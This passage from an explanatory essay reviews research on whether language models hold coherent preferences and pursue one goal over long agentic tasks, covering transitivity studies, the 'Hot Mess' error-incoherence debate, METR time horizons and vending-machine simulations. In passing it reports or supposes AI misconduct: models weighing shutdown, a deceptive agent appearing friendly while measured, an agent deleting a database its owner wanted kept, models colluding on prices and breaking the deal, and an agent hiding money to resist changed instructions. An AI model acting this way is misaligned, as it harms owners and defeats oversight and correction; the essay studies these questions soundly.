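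Five of the seven excluded models were among the eight least capable. The most extreme was Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first of two equally attractive tasks by 257 to 1. Since the researchers randomised the order, such a model's choices between tasks are effectively random, so we would expect many cycles. The weak models may therefore have had cycles mainly because they hardly compared the tasks, rather than because they had inconsistent preferences between them.

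Wang and colleagues prefer the result that includes every model, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is fair for judging whether someone could exploit a model, since anyone who controls the order of the options could. But GDPval provides only weak evidence about whether more capable models have better organised preferences among tasks. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since these tests.

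A model's stated preferences may not influence what it does. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use outcomes that models preferred as incentives for better work, and found no reliable effect. This is some reason to doubt that the models have those preferences, but a model might have them and be unable to try harder, or it might not believe that the reward is real.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs in which the model had something to lose. A model could pick 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points, but picking 3 would also bring a penalty, such as being shut down, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned the model free time. They tested eight models on six such consequences. Of the 48 combinations, only five showed what they counted as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no trade-off. But a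 model that always picks 3 isn't necessarily incoherent, because the instructions tell it to get as many points as possible and it may be indifferent to an imaginary shutdown.

### Good investments and irrelevant ones

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments without reasoning first. They described each investment by its expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Every model favoured an investment whenever it had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation than the alternative. Transitivity held in 85.7% of the relevant triples for Claude 4.5 Haiku, at least 95% for every other model, and 100% for four of them.

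The models did much worse with features that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same investment, ten of the twelve models strongly favoured one label. This is harmless, since the investment is the same either way. But adding a third investment that was worse than both also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Adding another food option had a similar effect on the slime mould.

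Model size makes no consistent difference to how sensitive models are to the third investment, after a rough correction for larger models responding more strongly to everything, including the return. Without the correction, the larger models seem more sensitive. On an index where 1 means the third investment had no effect, the smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 0.920 and the larger one 0.763, while the smaller Qwen 3 model scored 0.644 and the larger one 0.322. But the index measures changes in the odds of choosing each option, so it also reflects the larger models' stronger responses in general. To correct for this, we can estimate how much extra return would shift the odds as much as the third investment did. This is about 4.1 percentage points for the smaller Llama and 3.0 for the larger, and about 2.4 for the smaller Qwen and 2.6 for the larger.

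### One ranking or several?

A random-utility model treats cycles as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open models, using jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Suppose a model usually picks i over j and j over k, and its opinions of all three are equally noisy. Then we should find that

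P(i over k) ≥ the larger of P(i over j) and P(j over k)

The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. In one dilemma, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. The model gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

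Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones at different times. Each ranking would be like one director on the board, consistent on its own even though the majority preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, who allowed some outcomes to be noisier than others. If the value a model assigns to a horse varies widely, it might choose a flat over a kayak nearly every time, a horse over the flat 54% of the time and the horse over the kayak only 58% of the time. Those choices break the rule even though the model has a single ranking. But unequal noise can't explain the circular preferences among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because in a random-utility model the option with the higher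 average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

The number of rankings didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. Gemma 3 12B needed one ranking for jokes, while the larger and newer Gemma 4 31B needed about three. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for city populations, which have correct answers, so the need for several rankings may sometimes reflect muddled knowledge rather than competing values. All seven models were also much smaller than the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study, which showed cycles least often.

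### Are the models copying consistent people?

Language models may look more coherent as they become more capable simply because they get better at imitating human writing. For example, most people who write about flats would rather have a large one than a small one, and a model that imitates them better will reproduce that preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resembled one another more, and suspected that overlapping training text was a major reason. When they told a model to answer as particular politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, so the preferences we elicit depend on whom the model is playing.

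Models sometimes copy people's choices even where those choices are irrelevant. In an experiment from *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models learned that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. People could have chosen 28 just because it is the bigger number, but ChatGPT-4o always inferred that they preferred the first currency. The models then strongly favoured options in that currency themselves.

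Some inconsistency could also come from models imitating human writing. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of Ajayi and colleagues' comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people's writing is more contradictory on some subjects, and that models reproduce the contradictions. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

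Wang and colleagues think some preferences don't come from what developers trained the models to do. Models chose the shorter of two jobs more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Developers presumably want to sell AI that does tedious work, so they would have little reason to train models to avoid it. But many people have written about hating tedious work, so the models could also have picked up the tendency by imitating human writing.

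Copied preferences can still be consistent, and an observer can use them to predict a model's choices. But the preferences may change when someone asks the model to play a different person.

### What about weak models?

Llama 3.1 8B was the least capable of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, it always favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk, and its choices were transitive 99.4% of the time. On the ladders, it passed 60.0% of comparisons, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But when it chose between professional tasks, it favoured the first one by about 11 to 1.

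A weak model can therefore choose consistently between two investments described by two numbers each, yet barely be able to compare two long descriptions of work. The very small models that Mazeika and colleagues tested may have had similar trouble, since a model can't rank a carbon tax against a kayak if it doesn't understand what a carbon tax is. If so, more capable models are more consistent mainly because they understand more of the options, which might explain why the trend is clear across 500 assorted outcomes but hard to find elsewhere.

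Developers can also give a model consistent preferences directly, as a thermostat's maker does. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices then closely matched those attitudes.

### Does any of this show expected utility?

A model could rank 500 outcomes without any cycles and still violate expected utility in the way Allais described. To test whether a model follows expected utility, researchers have to look at how it deals with probabilities.

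Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's fitted utility for a lottery with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. In the earlier example, an even chance of a kayak or a flat should have a utility of 1, the same as a horse. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, and it also shrank for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates.

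This is evidence about expected utility, not just transitivity, but it has two weaknesses. An average gap can be small even if a model consistently overvalues certainty in a few kinds of choice. The utilities also come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility with lotteries. A model could satisfy all four of their axioms and still do badly on this test if the reliability of its answers didn't match the differences between its utilities.

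Buchanan and Foster assumed expected utility instead of testing it. They supposed that a model values an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Take one investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. With a β of 0.004, roughly that of Gemma 4, they are worth 4.5 and 6, so the model takes the riskier one. With a β of 0.011, roughly that of Ministral 3, they are worth about 3.6 and −1, so it takes the safer one. The formula fits most of the models' choices well. But a model that subtracted βσ² alone would choose almost identically, and that rule violates the Independence axiom.

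The most direct test of whether models combine beliefs and values is in Yamin, Tang and colleagues' *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave models information about patients and asked separately how likely each patient was to have a disease and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They looked for a single set of utilities that would explain all of a model's decisions, given its own probabilities.

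Suppose the penalty is 5 for missing the disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.6 for deferring. If the model assigns a patient a 30% chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the disease and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for ruling it out. Both exceed 0.6, so the model should defer. With these penalties, it should rule out the disease below 12%, diagnose it above 40% and defer in between. A model that defers on one patient at 30% but diagnoses another at 25% is inconsistent.

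Yamin and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were substantially but imperfectly consistent in this sense. All of the models also had trouble describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting different costs when a user asked. The past decisions of such a model are therefore a better guide to what it will do than its own account of its goals.

A perfect score on this test wouldn't prove that a model maximises expected utility, because any rule with two cut-offs, such as 12% and 40%, fits some set of utilities. To test for that, researchers would need at least three outcomes, as in the example of the mouse and the cheese. These could be no disease, mild disease and severe disease.

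## Do more capable AI agents hold to one goal over long tasks?

A model that makes consistent decisions about patients might still lose track of its goal partway through a long task. In most tests of preferences, the model gives one short answer and the researcher starts afresh. An agent that runs a shop or rewrites a large program must take thousands of actions toward the same goal, and each action changes what it faces next. The kind of failure also matters, because an agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal behaves much as Omohundro predicted, whereas errors that vary from one attempt to the next are more like lapses in attention.

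### The same mistake or a different one each time?

In the earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein, people judged more intelligent things to be less coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of AI models' errors. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues.) They gave each model the same task about 30 times and split its error into two parts:

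error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two models write programs that have to pass ten tests, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Model A always passes the same eight tests and fails the other two, so trying again never fixes its failures. Model B passes each test 80% of the time, at random, so trying again often does. Both fail a fifth of the tests on average, so both have an error of 0.2. Model A never varies, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Model B averages 0.8 on every test, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The other 0.16 of its error is variance, which makes its error-incoherence 0.16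 / 0.2 = 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, real software bugs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one question about disconnection on almost every attempt, but the researchers picked that example because its answers were among the most variable.

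The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had much more incoherent errors than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave the models more chance to catch their mistakes.

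Averaging several answers helped more. When the researchers did this with o4-mini on the science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If model B's results behaved this way, averaging four answers would cut its variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. But an agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged.

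The effect of model size depended on the experiment. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

### Learning to walk downhill

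Developers train language models to predict text, and it isn't obvious that such a model will learn to pursue a target over many steps. Hägele and colleagues studied this by training small models to imitate a program that does pursue a target. The program looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions by taking downhill steps of equal length.

The researchers recorded 20,000 of the program's journeys, each 4,096 steps long, and trained models to predict the next step from the current position. They then ran each model on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. An early mistake could put the model somewhere the original program would never have gone.

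The largest model had about 5 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the smallest. Larger models finished closer to the bottom of the bowl, but as model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it through a long series of actions. Some of the smaller models lost the path and stopped moving, which kept their variance down.

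If the same happened in large AI systems, they would come to aim at what their developers wanted before they could pursue it reliably. But when a small model gets stuck halfway down the slope, that point isn't its goal. RobertM, a forum writer, made this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a wrong aim. This seems right. The experiment also defines variance differently from the others. Its models always wrote the most likely next digit, so the variance is between runs from different starting points, not between attempts at the same task.

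### Objections to the measure

RobertM's main complaint was that the paper doesn't use "incoherence" in its usual sense. Suppose a third model fails each of the ten programming tests only 1% of the time, at random. Its error is 0.01 and its squared bias is 0.0001, so its error-incoherence is 99%. Whenever a model fails at random in this way, its error-incoherence equals its pass rate, so it appears more incoherent as it improves.

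Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model is still better for developers than one whose errors are mostly bias. If it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. He made an exception for bad goals that training itself had rewarded. This is a reasonable answer about what the failures would look like, but in giving it he concedes that the score doesn't measure anything about the 99% of cases in which the model succeeds.

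The score also has little to do with the expected-utility axioms. Suppose the right result for the traveller with the three taxis is to stay in Berkeley and keep the $150. If he rides the same circle on every attempt, his error is all bias and his error-incoherence is 0, even though his preferences are circular. Conversely, a commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to play at random. An expert at rock-paper-scissors does this, and the variation is not a sign of inconsistent goals.

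*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the link between longer reasoning and less consistent answers may come from the questions. Suppose a short argument can support only one answer to a question, but longer arguments can make any of three answers look plausible. Long attempts will then produce a wider spread of answers than short ones, whichever model makes them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove this problem. The correlation could still help predict how agents fail on long tasks, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes an agent stop pursuing its goal.

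*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, objects that the measure pools failures with different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a database that its owner wanted to keep. It may have read the owner's warning and later forgotten it, never looked for a warning, or understood the warning and deleted the database anyway. The post suggests repeating the warning just before the decision and giving the agent a way to ask for more information. If neither stops the agent, its values are probably at fault. The writer expects forgetting to explain most of the failures but hasn't tested this. If that is right, the failures are better evidence about the agent's memory than about its preferences.

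The measure could also miss an agent that hides a bad goal. Sohl-Dickstein said such an agent would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve something its developers didn't want. But the bias would show up only if the agent acted on its goal during the test. RobertM thought a deceptive agent would look friendly while researchers were measuring it, and any errors it made then might be ordinary ones.

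Another commenter gave the best defence of the paper's relevance, arguing that a very capable agent with the wrong goal should know how to pursue it and should therefore fail in the same direction each time. Scattered failures are some evidence that an agent isn't like this. The commenter considered the evidence extremely weak but welcomed having any way to study the question, which seems about right.

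The researchers changed their wording in response. The conference-page abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". One of them suggested the even narrower "cross-sample error-consistency" and acknowledged that the paper didn't study how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt agree with each other. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. In its new version, Hägele and colleagues describe their results as only "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents. They kept the claim that longer tasks bring more incoherent errors, which they consider their most robust finding.

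### A week of work

If longer tasks lead to more scattered failures, we might expect agents to be poor at long tasks. They are rapidly getting better at them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

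P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human's time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For example, an agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a b of 1 would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week. It also reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would make them about ten times longer each year.

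The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Cotra's twelve hours was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of 40 hours might be anywhere from 17 to 92. The doubling time was much more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

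The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a human two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

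A time horizon also measures how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent works on them. An agent with a one-week horizon may finish the work in an afternoon, so the figure doesn't show that it can hold to a goal for a week.

An agent may be able to complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes, without any change in its goals. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has about an even chance of finishing 69 steps. An agent that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps has the same chance of finishing about 693. Better agents can therefore make fewer random mistakes without necessarily making more systematic ones, which may explain how they improve at long tasks while their remaining failures stay scattered.

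Agents do worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as success. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. METR (2026) also reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

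In the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the update's tasks that require judgment, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI also gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

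These failures could come from a lack of skill or a lack of persistence. The subtask method in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) can separate the two. Suppose a model's skill at measuring and stacking blocks should let it build a tower of ten, random choices would produce a tower of two, and the model builds a tower of eight. It has then achieved (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 75% of the improvement over chance that its skill allows. The paper tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on gathering information, thinking carefully and carrying out plans. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly similar across these tasks, and encouraging it to try harder made only a moderate difference. Nobody seems to have applied this method to week-long tasks, so we can't tell how much of the growth in time horizons comes from agents using their abilities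 more fully.

### A year of selling snacks

A simulated business tests persistence more directly, because the agent has to keep making related decisions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

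These were some of the average final balances over five runs in September 2026:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

The best vending agents used their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, and their performance showed no sign of getting worse. In 2021, Ngo imagined an agent that forgets what it is doing if it runs for a week or a month. These agents don't seem to have that problem, though a simulated year takes much less time than a real one. They also have tools for taking notes and setting reminders, which may account for some of their persistence.

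The agents' remaining failures seem to be consistent. By one estimate, a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. That is $47,000 more than GPT-6 Astra's average, which has a margin of only $1,074. If we treat $63,000 as the right result and apply Hägele and colleagues' formula, variance accounts for less than 1% of the error, whether that margin is a standard deviation or a standard error. A very long task can therefore produce errors that are almost all bias. But GPT-6 Astra may have fallen short because it is a mediocre negotiator, not because it was steadily pursuing some other goal, which is RobertM's point about ability again.

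Real businesses are harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents come up with their own businesses and try to make money from actual customers. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made a total of 12 sales, and all had lost money, with the largest loss at $503. Many human businesses also lose money at first, so these losses don't show that the agents had abandoned their goal.

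An agent's goal could also drift over a long task. Suppose an agent told to maximise a shop's profit gradually comes to care more about keeping its suppliers happy. If this happens in every run, the lost profit shows up as bias. If the agent comes to favour suppliers in one run and tidy shelves in the next, much of the loss shows up as variance. *From drift to hot mess failures* proposes measuring how unreliable agents become over long chains of actions, but it offers no new results. The final bank balance alone can't show whether an agent drifted, because one that favours its suppliers too much and one that negotiates badly may end up with the same amount of money.

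### Whose goal is it?

The vending agent's instructions tell it to maximise its bank balance over the year and say that nothing else will count. Its success shows that it can carry out an assigned task for a long time, but not that it would care about money if the instructions didn't mention it. The best vending agents seem to want money in Soares's behavioural sense, but Andon Labs could presumably change what they want by editing a sentence in the instructions, which was Christiano's objection to Soares.

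Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test as one of "long-horizon agentic reliability". This seems a better description than Andon Labs' term, "coherence", because an agent could do well and still violate the expected-utility axioms. Suppose the agent chooses between suppliers' offers as Allais described, and takes a certain profit of $300 over a 90% chance of $400. If its goal is the highest expected balance, this choice costs it $60 on average, which would be hard to notice in a final balance of $15,000.

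Behaviour that looks inconsistent may also serve the assigned goal. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that they agree on a minimum price, and soon sold below it. If it was trying to make as much money as possible, breaking the agreement may have been consistent with that goal. Or it may have forgotten the agreement. Researchers could test this by reminding it of the agreement each time it sets a price and checking whether it still sells below the minimum.

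If an agent reliably carries out long tasks, an observer could predict that it will try to get around each new obstacle, but would have less reason to predict that it will resist a new instruction.

Developers could test this by changing the vending agent's instructions in July, telling it to give away as much stock as possible by December. An agent that only follows instructions should start giving away snacks. If the vending agent hid some of the money first, or argued that the change would hurt profits, that would be better evidence of a lasting preference than earning another $5,000.
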